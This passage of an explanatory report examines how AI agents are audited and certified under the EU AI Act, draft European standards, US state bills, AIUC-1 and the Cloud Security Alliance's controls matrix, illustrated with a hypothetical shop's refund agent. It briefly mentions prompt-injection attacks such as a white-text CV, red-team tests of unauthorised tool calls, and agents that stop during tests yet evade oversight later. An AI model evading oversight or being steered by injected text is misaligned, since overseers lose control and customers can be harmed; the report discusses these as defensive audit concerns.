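The stop button is easier to audit because an assessor can press it and see whether emails stop going out. Like MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF, however, the text sets no time limit, and it does not cover tasks that the agent has already passed to another agent. Nannini and colleagues add a more speculative problem, that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could produce agents that evade oversight. An agent that stops during a test could still evade oversight later.

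**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions, which gives an auditor a figure to check. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interactions with people and other systems, and must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, such as the white-text CV.

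The article does not mention permissions. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard applying it to tool-using systems must still address them, because an agent that can only read the applicant database and send two fixed emails can do limited harm even when an attack succeeds. Their reasoning is persuasive, but an auditor who relied on it today would be enforcing a requirement inferred from the article. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts as it adapts in use and nobody can trace the drift, since its provider can no longer show that the system in use is the one it assessed.

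**Article 26** covers the deployer, which here is the shop if it bought the agent from someone else. The shop has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider if it may present a risk. These duties are easy to check on paper, but the shop has to work out from the provider's instructions whether one trained recruiter is enough to oversee 360 decisions an hour. If the instructions are vague, they weaken the shop's oversight.

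### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The shop would meet the third condition if it bought its refund agent from a supplier and then used it on job applications. A manager could make this change without a programmer by giving the agent access to a new mailbox and rewriting its instructions. The shop would then be responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and self-assessment that its supplier never prepared.

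The European Union amended this article in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation requires the original supplier to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. Suppliers of general office agents have a strong incentive to include such a clause in their terms, so a shop that repurposes one of these agents may well get no help from the supplier.

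The amended article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For an agent, this could involve many companies, since the supplier of each connected tool might need an agreement. The European Parliament and Council exempt most free and open-source components and add breaches of both duties to the list of offences that carry fines. An auditor could ask to see the agreements, but they cover what suppliers must disclose and would not determine what a connected tool lets the agent do.

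### What the duties on models reach

An agent usually runs on another company's model, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards. Model providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also evaluate them, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

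These duties cover only the model. A provider might test whether its model follows instructions hidden in documents, and the result would help anyone building an agent. But the provider doesn't know that the shop has connected the model to a payment account, or what the limit is. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the agent as two regulatory objects, often with two responsible companies. The refund agent's model may therefore be subject to extensive duties while the system that gives it access to money is subject to hardly any.

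The Omnibus brings supervision of the model and the system closer together in one situation. If the same company or corporate group provides both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over the system, with some exceptions. A model developer that sells its own recruitment agent would normally answer to the AI Office, while a shop that uses the agent would still answer to its national authority.

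### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Open requirements such as "appropriate level" and "effectively overseen" are normal in EU product law. The legislature sets the essential requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail at the Commission's request. A standard counts as harmonised once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. Providers may comply by other means, but must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

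ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. It also lets an organisation decide which AI risks to accept in light of its own aims, whereas the Act requires protection for people outside the organisation. A recruiter's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show good management, but an authority need not treat it as proof of compliance with any requirement in Articles 9 to 15.

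The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate set of standards for the Act. Nannini and colleagues studied the working documents of January 2026:

| Draft | Subject | State in early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18286 | the provider's quality-management system | public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | logs, transparency and human oversight | working draft |
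| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | working draft |

The most advanced draft standard, prEN 18286, is the one that resembles ISO/IEC 42001. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. A presumption of conformity based on this standard would cover only the provider's procedures.

For agents, prEN 18282 probably matters more. It covers the attacks that tools make possible and where in the system to enforce limits on access. According to Nannini and colleagues, it lists open-ended code execution as a risk, which would affect coding agents most. They also note that much of the security research on agents, including the security group OWASP's list of the ten main risks, appeared too late for the drafters to use. Most drafts were confidential, so they inferred what the standards should contain from the Act itself. Their paper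 therefore cannot show that the final text will keep an enforceable permission requirement.

CEN and CENELEC have publicly recognised that agents present distinct compliance problems, and the draft risk-management standard requires providers to consider a system's autonomy. The Future Society, a policy organisation, nevertheless expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. A requirement to consider autonomy could still be insufficient, because an auditor would also need the standard to specify what the provider must do as a result.

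The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote. The delay had already affected the law, since the European Parliament and Council cite it among their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

### The new dates

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. The later dates also apply to the rules for deployers and to Article 25. The start date for the transparency duty remained 2 August 2026. In October 2026, the refund agent is therefore already subject to its main duty under the Act, while the job-screening agent has more than a year before its much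 longer list of duties takes effect.

Some agents will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council explain that if one unit was sold in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. This rule suits machines, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months or connects a new tool. Either could be a significant change, so a company that hopes to rely on the exemption would be wise to keep a dated record of both.

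### Guidance, and who does the checking

Nannini and colleagues found that as of early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, tool use or changes in behaviour during operation. The Commission's help desk for the Act described its thoughts on agents as "only preliminary". In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended the Commission's task of writing guidelines to Article 26, alongside Articles 8 to 15 and 25, but set no deadline. Those guidelines could give fuller answers on agents. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the job-screening agent's provider has to comply.

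The same law added the word "agentic" to the Act, so Zenity's claim that the word does not appear there is no longer true. It appears in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessment body is competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI". The European Parliament and Council did not define the term. Another code already covers generative systems built on general-purpose models, so it isn't obvious which of the two a body would need to assess an agent like the shop's.

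The code would not help with the job-screening agent because, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment body. A recruitment agent's provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, which an authority may examine later. When an outside body does assess an agent, for example as part of a medical device, the code shows that somebody has judged the body competent in such technology, but it does not list what the body should test.

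### Audit measures in Illinois and California

US states have addressed outside audits more directly. Illinois SB 315 concerns a duty to undergo them. Such a duty ensures independent review, but the auditor still needs criteria, and an audit of a developer's safety procedures could omit the permissions a customer gives to an agent.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have a state agency set up a public register where AI auditors must enrol before carrying out audits required by state law, and where people could report misconduct. The shop could use the register to find out who its auditor is and where to complain. Enrolment would not establish that the auditor knows how to test a refund limit, and the bill contains no common control objectives for auditors to apply to agents.

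The spring 2025 version of California's SB 813 would go further towards certification by letting the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury could cite the certificate in its defence. Each body would propose its own plan for auditing products and reducing risk, so one might require tests of whether an agent can exceed its permissions while another might only review documents. Both certificates would carry legal protection, which would give developers a reason to prefer the easier one unless the attorney general refused to designate bodies whose plans lacked such tests.

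## 2025–2026: what certification standards for agents require

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents released in mid-2025, requires tests of an agent's permissions, whereas California's SB 813 would leave such tests to each certifying body's discretion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for agents, publishes the standard. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, reports that AIUC presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report that software suppliers commonly show business customers as evidence of their security. Zeltser adds that existing certifications do not cover prompt injection or unauthorised agent actions.

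An AIUC-1 certificate covers particular agents, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), an AIUC-1 assessment begins with choosing which agents to include, usually those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. Schellman is an audit firm and was the first that AIUC authorised to assess against the standard, so it has an interest in the scheme's success. Companies can also get the certificate through BSI, the British standards body, which advertises it in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

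### Six domains and 49 requirements

AIUC-1 groups its requirements into six domains. The numbers below come from LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a third-party edition of the January 2026 version.

| Domain | Requirements | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Data and privacy | 7 | which data the agent may use, reach and reveal |
| B. Security | 9 | attacks on the agent, and limits on its access and actions |
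| C. Safety | 12 | harmful or out-of-scope outputs |
| D. Reliability | 4 | false outputs and unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | owners, failure plans, suppliers and logs |
| F. Society | 2 | use of the agent for cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

That makes 49 requirements, but other counts give 51. Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial index, listed 51 in March 2026, and ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* gave the same number in August. Aguardic, which sells software for enforcing AI policies, counted 49 active requirements in May. The difference probably comes from the numbering. The accountability requirements run from E001 to E017 but skip E007 and E014. If AIUC withdrew those two or merged them into others, it has issued 51 requirements, of which 49 are in force. AIUC publishes no single total, according to *AIUC-1*, an entry in an online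 wiki on AI security.

Each requirement has an identifier, such as D003, and is roughly a control objective. The more specific controls beneath it, such as D003.1, serve that objective. LatticeFlow AI calls the requirements "controls", which is one reason the counts are confusing. AIUC marks each requirement as required or optional, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes. Which controls apply also depends on what the agent can do, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard. An agent that only reads and writes email should not need controls for telephone calls.

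Much of AIUC's standard for agents would apply equally well to a chatbot. Ten of the twelve safety requirements concern outputs, such as angry replies, biased content or unsanctioned medical advice. These matter to the shop because its agent writes to customers all day, but they are not agent-specific under the two-part test. About six of the standard's 49 requirements directly concern what an agent may access or do, or the records of its actions.

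### The requirements on action

B006 requires safeguards that restrict an agent's access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives", in LatticeFlow AI's wording. This goes further than MAP 3.3 in the AI RMF, which covers documenting a system's scope, because B006's safeguards must also keep the agent within that scope.

The control objective for the refund agent would be that it can look up orders, answer customers, refund existing orders and hand tasks to the parcel-tracing agent, and can do nothing else. One control for this would be payment credentials that allow refunds only to the original card. An auditor would ask for a list of the agent's credentials and connections, the payment service's own record of what those credentials permit, and the result of an attempt to pay a new account. The list must include every credential the agent can reach,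 even a spare password the shop never meant it to use.

According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, B006 applies when an agent exceeds its scope through a chain of reasoning or a hallucinated tool call. On this reading, B006 covers mistakes as well as attacks, so the shop couldn't satisfy it just by filtering malicious emails.

D003 requires safeguards that prevent individual tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. The $200 gate is an obvious control here. Aguardic's product works similarly, comparing each call with a list of permitted tools and with limits on the values the agent may pass to them. The auditor would want the gate's settings, a log of the calls it held back, and the outcome of a test request for $250.

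An instruction telling an agent never to refund more than $200 should not be enough to enforce that limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its security guidance for agents that authorisation through prompt instructions alone is insufficient because an attacker can manipulate the prompt. That guidance is not part of the AIUC-1 standard, though, and summaries of the standard's requirement D003 leave some doubt about what it demands. LatticeFlow AI writes "safeguards and technical controls", while CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* has "safeguards or technical controls". If the second is right, the requirement alone might allow a company to rely on a written rule, but the controls beneath D003 include authorisation and validation of tool calls, which makes that reading harder to defend.

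D004 requires qualified outsiders to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months for the failures that D003 is meant to prevent. At the shop, a tester could write in as a customer and ask for a refund on an order that doesn't exist, a refund above the limit, or another customer's address. The evidence would be a dated report that identifies the version of the agent, the calls the tester tried to provoke and the ones that got through. D004 sets no pass mark, but the certification rules require an agent to reach certain benchmarks in quarterly evaluations.

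E015 calls for logs of the system's "processes, actions, and model outputs", where the law permits, so that people can investigate incidents and explain the agent's behaviour. A list of conversations alone might pass under ISO/IEC 42001 but would not meet E015, because E015 also covers actions.

An auditor could pick one refund and ask the shop to trace it from the customer's email to the payment. NHIMG's *AIUC-1 compliance depends on a control plane for AI agents* lists three signs that logs are not ready for audit: the records are scattered, they lack session context, or they have no stable link between an action and the policy that allowed it. If the shop's staff had to combine records from the mail server and the payment service to explain one refund, the logging would be too weak by this measure. These signs are advice, so an auditor might accept weaker logs.

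E009 requires continuous monitoring of outsiders' access to the AI system and its data. Suppose the shop buys its parcel-tracing agent from a courier, and the agent reads the order database. The shop could give the agent its own credentials and set an alert for when it opens an order nobody passed to it. The auditor would ask which outsiders have access, what they opened last month, and how staff responded to a recent alert. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001's supplier control, E009 covers what the courier's agent does with the shop's data.

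A003, a requirement from the privacy domain, belongs with these five. It limits the data an agent can reach to what its task needs. A shop that applied it strictly would let the agent see only the orders of the customer whose email it is answering. This would largely prevent the agent from revealing one customer's address to another, without a rule about sequences of actions.

### Totals, stopping and failure plans

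All these requirements depend on limits the shop writes. If its declared objective for the agent is "customer service", an auditor has little to test under B006, just as under MAP 3.3. The AIUC-1 assessor probably has more opportunity to object, because a vague scope makes it hard to test for out-of-scope decisions, but the requirements don't specify how narrow the scope has to be.

The five $180 refunds on one order show a related problem, because each call is authorised and satisfies the plain wording of D003. An assessor could find a breach only if the shop had declared a limit per order. An imaginative outside tester might try repeated requests under D004, and a good report would mention the $900 total, but it would still be hard to say which requirement the shop had failed.

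AIUC-1 has weak requirements for stopping an agent. The closest is C009, under which people must be able to intervene in real time and address "harmful or erroneous AI outputs promptly". This does not clearly cover halting an agent in the middle of a series of payments. C009 also sets no time limit and does not extend to tasks the agent has delegated. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, provides for a stop button in high-risk systems. C009 itself is about outputs, although the controls beneath it may be more specific and a sensible assessor would ask about halting the agent anyway.

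The failure plans have a similar bias. E001 requires a plan for privacy and security breaches, E002 for harmful outputs, and E003 for hallucinated outputs that cause customers substantial financial loss. If the refund agent misread the returns policy and paid $20,000 to customers who were owed nothing, none of these plans would clearly apply, because there would be no breach, no abusive email, and no financial loss to customers. Yet this is among the more likely ways for a refund agent to fail. E004 requires a named lead for changes that need formal approval, so the auditor could at least find out who approved the version that made the mistake. That lead's responsibility is narrower than that of Koch's accountable owner, who is responsible for the refunds themselves.

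### The revisions of 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed 26 requirements and added categories of evidence and a scoping questionnaire, according to the wiki entry *AIUC-1*. Mindgard reports that the revision also introduced controls for voice agents. The evidence categories and the questionnaire are less conspicuous but probably matter more to an auditor. The categories make it more likely that two assessors will ask for the same material, and the questionnaire, which covers the agent's capabilities, makes it harder for a company to leave out controls it would rather avoid.

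The revision of 15 April updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, an explainer from CraftedTrust, which sells evidence tools for such reviews. Much of the revision deals with two protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A. MCP is a common way to connect agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides those tools. A2A, which Google introduced, lets agents communicate with each other. The shop might use MCP to connect the refund agent to the payment service, and A2A to connect it to the courier's agent.

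| Item | Subject in April 2026 | What it could mean for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B006.1, B006.3 | only approved MCP servers, contained while they run | the agent cannot connect to a payment tool that nobody at the shop has approved |
| B008.2, B008.3 | authentication of callers and encryption across model interfaces, MCP and A2A | the payment service can reject a request from an unknown program |
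| D003.1, D003.3 | authorisation, validation and logging of MCP tool calls | the log shows which tool the agent used for each refund |
| A003.3, A003.4 | verifiable agent identities and narrow permissions, some granted only when needed | the refund agent and the parcel-tracing agent no longer share credentials |
| E009 | monitoring of third parties' access becomes mandatory | the shop has to watch what the courier's agent reads |

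The identity controls address a problem that neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers. If each agent can prove its identity cryptographically, the payment service's records can show which one issued a disputed refund. The shop still has to decide how much, if anything, the parcel-tracing agent may refund. Identity makes that rule enforceable, and narrow permissions could encode it, but according to CraftedTrust, the revision doesn't call for a statement of how much authority one agent passes to the next.

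According to CraftedTrust, E009 changed because MCP servers and third-party agents can appear while a system is running. A supplier questionnaire that the shop completed in January would not include a tool the agent first connected to in March. The change also means that two agents certified in the same spring may have met different standards, since third-party monitoring was optional in March and became mandatory in the April text. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of the standard an agent was certified under. On a quarterly schedule, further revisions fall in July and October.

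### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, instead extended its large existing matrix of controls for cloud services. The resulting *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The association says version 1.1 raised the number to 247 and kept the 18 domains. One domain deals entirely with model security, including threats such as poisoning. STAR for AI, the certification scheme based on the matrix, has a public registry where buyers can look up the results.

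The Alliance has so many objectives partly because it uses the term for many activities, not only for results. The first objective, on audit policy, requires an organisation to establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain audit policies and procedures. The second requires independent assessments at least once a year. An auditor can easily check both, but neither specifies what an AI system must or must not do.

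The objective written for agents is AIS-11, and its whole text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." It is agent-specific, but two assessors could easily disagree about what counts as a boundary. The Alliance deals with this through separate guidance for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives five checks for a company that uses AI services from others. The auditor verifies that:

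- the company's acceptable-use policy addresses agents and has reached the relevant staff;
- employees receive training on what agents can do and where they fail, before they use them;
- the company approves each agent-enabled tool on the basis of a documented risk assessment;
- it monitors use for policy violations, inappropriate actions and unexpected behaviour;
- it requires suppliers to document their products' agent features and the controls on them.

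Two auditors using this list would ask the shop for much the same documents, so the guidance makes AIS-11 far easier to audit than its wording alone does. But the shop could pass all five checks without a working refund gate, because none of them requires the auditor to request a $250 refund or examine what the payment credentials permit. The list suits a company whose staff use an assistant that someone else built and configured. It suits the shop less well because, even if it bought the agent, the shop chose the refund limit and handed over the credentials itself.

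Other objectives partly make up for this. Under AIS-02, on baseline security, the auditor checks, among other things, whether access policies enforce least privilege and whether the company reviews them periodically. Under AIS-10, on output validation, the auditor confirms that the safeguards also address "excessive agency", the security field's term for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. AIS-10 also requires regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and evidence that the company acted on the findings. An auditor who combined AIS-02, AIS-10 and AIS-11 would come fairly close to B006 and D003, although the three objectives don't specify how often "regular" red teaming must take place.

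The Alliance plans to add an annex to STAR for AI. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) lists validation protocols for October to December 2026, pilot assessments and assessor training for the first half of 2027, and public registry entries for the second half. The Alliance intends to align the annex with the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 Campus Technology had no specific control text to report, so the annex can't yet count as a source of objectives. The validation protocols will probably be the most useful part, because the checks under AIS-11 lack them.

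### The crosswalk between the two schemes

The two publishers cooperate. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry, which also lists results under the Alliance's own matrix. The Alliance also drafted a crosswalk, *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, which identifies gaps and overlaps between AIUC-1 and version 1.0 of the matrix to help organisations certified under AIUC-1 meet the matrix as well.

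That purpose implies that an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't satisfy the matrix by itself. The matrix covers the supply chain behind an AI service, and AIUC-1 has no controls for cloud or model providers. For an agent's actions, the more serious gap is that meeting the matrix may not satisfy AIUC-1. A crosswalk could reasonably match B006 to AIS-11, because both are about keeping an agent within bounds, but the match would not mean that evidence for one is enough for the other. A company could satisfy the customer checks under AIS-11 with a policy, training records and supplier documents, while B006 requires safeguards that restrict the agent.

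The crosswalk also went out of date quickly. The Alliance took comments on it until 28 December 2025, before the January and April revisions of AIUC-1 and before version 1.1 of the matrix. The matrix's numbering also seems to have changed. An account based on the earlier edition lists AIS-09 as the objective for output validation, but in version 1.1 AIS-09 covers inputs and AIS-10 covers outputs. A company that used the old references with the new text could collect evidence for the wrong objective.

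### Four standards compared on hallucination and unauthorised action

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares how AIUC-1, STAR for AI, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 treat hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict of interest and say they tried to limit it by applying the same criteria to all four, relying on the published texts and including AIUC-1's disadvantages.

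They found that requirements on hallucination range from highly prescriptive to highly abstract. The table shows these findings beside the same comparison for unauthorised action, which draws on the texts discussed above and in the section on NIST and ISO.

| Standard | Hallucination, according to Trout and colleagues | Unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 | dedicated controls, such as filters that check whether an answer has a basis in a source, and citations for users; the agent must pass outside tests | dedicated requirements on access (B006) and tool calls (D003), with outside tests at least every three months (D004) |
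| AI RMF with the Generative AI Profile | a named risk with recommended safeguards, all voluntary | no named risk; general items on scope, oversight and deactivation, all voluntary |
| STAR for AI | no specific control; the objective on output validation covers it, without prescribing a remedy | a specific objective (AIS-11), with further checks on least privilege and excessive agency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | no mention; the nearest control concerns verification and validation | no specific control; the nearest ones concern intended use and event logs |

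AIUC-1 ranks first and ISO/IEC 42001 last on both hallucination and limits on access, but the order of the other two depends on the question. NIST's profile ranks higher on hallucination because it concentrates on generated content. The Alliance ranks higher on access limits because it started from cybersecurity, where limiting access is an older concern than preventing false statements. A company choosing between these two for a refund agent would choose badly if it relied on the hallucination comparison.

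The comparison also depends on what "prescriptive" means. Trout and colleagues rate both AIUC-1 and the matrix as "deep" in technical detail, yet the customer checks for AIS-11 contain little technical detail. They also separate AIUC-1 from the rest because only AIUC-1 makes the certificate conditional on measured performance. STAR for AI and ISO/IEC 42001 require testing, and the AI RMF recommends it, but none of the three sets a benchmark. This is probably the most important difference for the shop's auditor. Under the other three, a shop could test its gate, find that one oversized refund in ten gets through, record the result properly and still argue that it had followed the document.

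Trout and colleagues accept that AIUC-1's detail makes it more rigid and burdensome than the others, and "something of a moving target". ISO/IEC 42001 gives weaker guarantees to outsiders but applies to almost any organisation and can go years without revision. Schellman advises using both, ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation and AIUC-1 for its most autonomous agents. This is broadly sensible, but Schellman assesses companies against AIUC-1 and so has an interest in recommending it.

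AIUC-1, a standard written for agents, has specific requirements for hallucination and unauthorised action. But an auditor checking whether somebody can stop the agent would find a better objective in the AI RMF, the voluntary framework of 2023. Its MANAGE 2.4 is about deactivating the system itself, whereas C009 in AIUC-1 is about the system's outputs.

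## 2025–2026: what a certificate shows about an agent

AIUC-1 certification depends partly on how an agent performs in tests. The certificate's value therefore depends on what those tests measure, who runs them, and how closely the tested agent resembles the one a customer uses.

### From scoping to the quarterly retest

In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC said that outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the agent's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

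| Step | What happens | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | choice of agents, with their tools and data | the vendor, with its auditor |
| Gap assessment | comparison of existing safeguards and documents with the requirements | AIUC or the auditor |
| Closing gaps | new policies, procedures and technical safeguards | the vendor, with help from AIUC |
| Technical testing | attacks and difficult requests, to see how the agent behaves | AIUC |
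| Audit of operational controls | review of policies, settings and logs | an auditor such as Schellman, BSI or Sensiba |
| Certificate | valid for 12 months | AIUC |
| Retests | at least every three months | AIUC |

The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. The vendor pays. AIUC has no list price, and Mindgard reports that the cost depends on deployment size, the choice of auditor and the amount of repair work.

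Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. The shop could seek a certificate for its refund agent and leave out the parcel-tracing agent. A customer who read only "AIUC-1 certified" on the shop's website would not know that the audit excluded half of the refund process. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined.

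In the next two steps, as Schellman describes them, AIUC's team carries out a gap assessment and then works with the company to close the gaps, which can include rewriting policies and changing the technical implementation. AIUC then tests the result. This is efficient and probably makes some agents safer, but it also gives AIUC a reason to think well of any safeguard it helped design.

Auditors differ in how far they stay out of this work. Schellman describes itself as only an independent assessor, with no consulting or advisory role, but when it announced the partnership in February (Schellman, 2026), it listed "certification guidance" among its tasks. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* offers help with identifying gaps and a roadmap for the audit. Explaining the process to a client is harmless, but an auditor that tells the client how to build the refund gate will later assess its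 own advice.

In the technical tests, AIUC looks for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Schellman says the tests evaluate the system's performance in production, which makes them more realistic than tests on a demonstration copy. The auditor's part, which BSI calls the Operational Controls Audit, includes governance, policies and processes. The auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026). At the shop, AIUC would try to get a $250 refund past the gate, and the auditor would check the gate's settings and who can change them.

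AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a worked example in which the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent "can use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits assigned" to it. As evidence, AIUC lists the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls (D003.1), rate or transaction limits (D003.2), records of the calls (D003.3) and a test that attempts unauthorised actions (D004.1). The test report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and any remaining risk.

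This objective passes both parts of the test set out at the start, because it concerns actions and authority, and two assessors would ask for much the same evidence. But AIUC describes human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4) as a supplemental control, which applies only if the vendor has selected it. A refund agent could therefore earn the certificate without an approval gate if other limits kept it within its authority, so customers have to ask which controls the vendor chose.

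A company has to keep passing the quarterly tests to stay certified, but Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failure, such as a repair deadline or a suspension. A buyer therefore can't tell from the certificate whether the agent passed its latest retest, and Zeltser recommends asking for the evidence from that retest.

### Which agents have a certificate

| Company | What the certificate covers | Announced |
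| --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | voice agents | by February 2026 |
| Intercom | Fin, a customer-service agent | undated |
| UiPath | document-processing software, agents and an assistant for office automation | March 2026 |
| Fieldguide | agents that help accountants with audits | May 2026 |
| BlackLine | a platform for companies' financial operations | November 2026 |

The table is incomplete, and it omits Cresta, whose customer-service platform Sensiba audited, because Sensiba's announcement does not mention a certificate. BlackLine, the most recent, calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide (2026) made a similar claim for audit and advisory software, and UiPath (2026) for enterprise automation. These claims suggest that the certificate is still rare enough to be useful in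 marketing.

Three of the five companies helped write the standard: UiPath and Intercom, which both call themselves founding technical contributors, and ElevenLabs. Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, which is a good reason to include them, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

Fin is the closest of the five to the shop's refund agent. If the shop bought Fin, Intercom's certificate would be good evidence that somebody had tested the product by attacking it and had examined the company behind it. But the certificate would not cover the shop's own credentials, refund rules or limit. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board about the same gap for banks. It proposed telling them that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate that a specific AI use case is appropriately configured" for the bank.

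### What 2,000 clean tests establish

UiPath says its products went through more than 2,000 test scenarios. Intercom gives a figure of more than 1,000, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* gives more than 5,000 for ElevenLabs. Elementary statistics can show how much this many tests would establish under ideal conditions.

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, and that each test is an independent draw from the cases it meets in use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

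(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 2,000 tests and no failures, the 95% upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 30 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | up to 15 |
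| 5,000 | 0.06% | up to 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 |

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could thus pass 2,000 tests without a failure and still fail 15 times a day. If each failure were a mistaken $200 refund, the shop would lose $3,000 a day. The true rate may well be much lower, or even zero, since the bound only rules out higher rates. To rule out more than one failure a day, the shop would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

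The published figures don't support even the 0.15% bound, because the companies report how many scenarios they faced but not how many they failed. A single failure in 2,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.24%. The total also covers several products and kinds of failure. If UiPath's 2,000 scenarios were spread evenly over three products and the five risks that Schellman lists, each product would have had about 133 tests for unsafe tool calls. With no failures, the bound for that risk would be a little over 2%. UiPath has not published the actual split, so a buyer who cares about payments would have to ask for it.

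### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but many of these tests resemble each other. Mindgard, which sells such testing, says "5,000+ scenarios" refers to coverage across categories of attack. One category can contain many versions of the same attack, for example in different languages. Suppose 2,000 scenarios were variants of 40 techniques, and an agent that resisted one version of a technique always resisted the rest. The tests would provide about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 7%.

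In Sensiba's account, the vendor gets the certificate after fixing the weaknesses that the technical tests reveal. If the tester then repeats the same scenarios, a clean result shows that the vendor fixed those cases, but it is weaker evidence about untested cases. New scenarios would be more informative.

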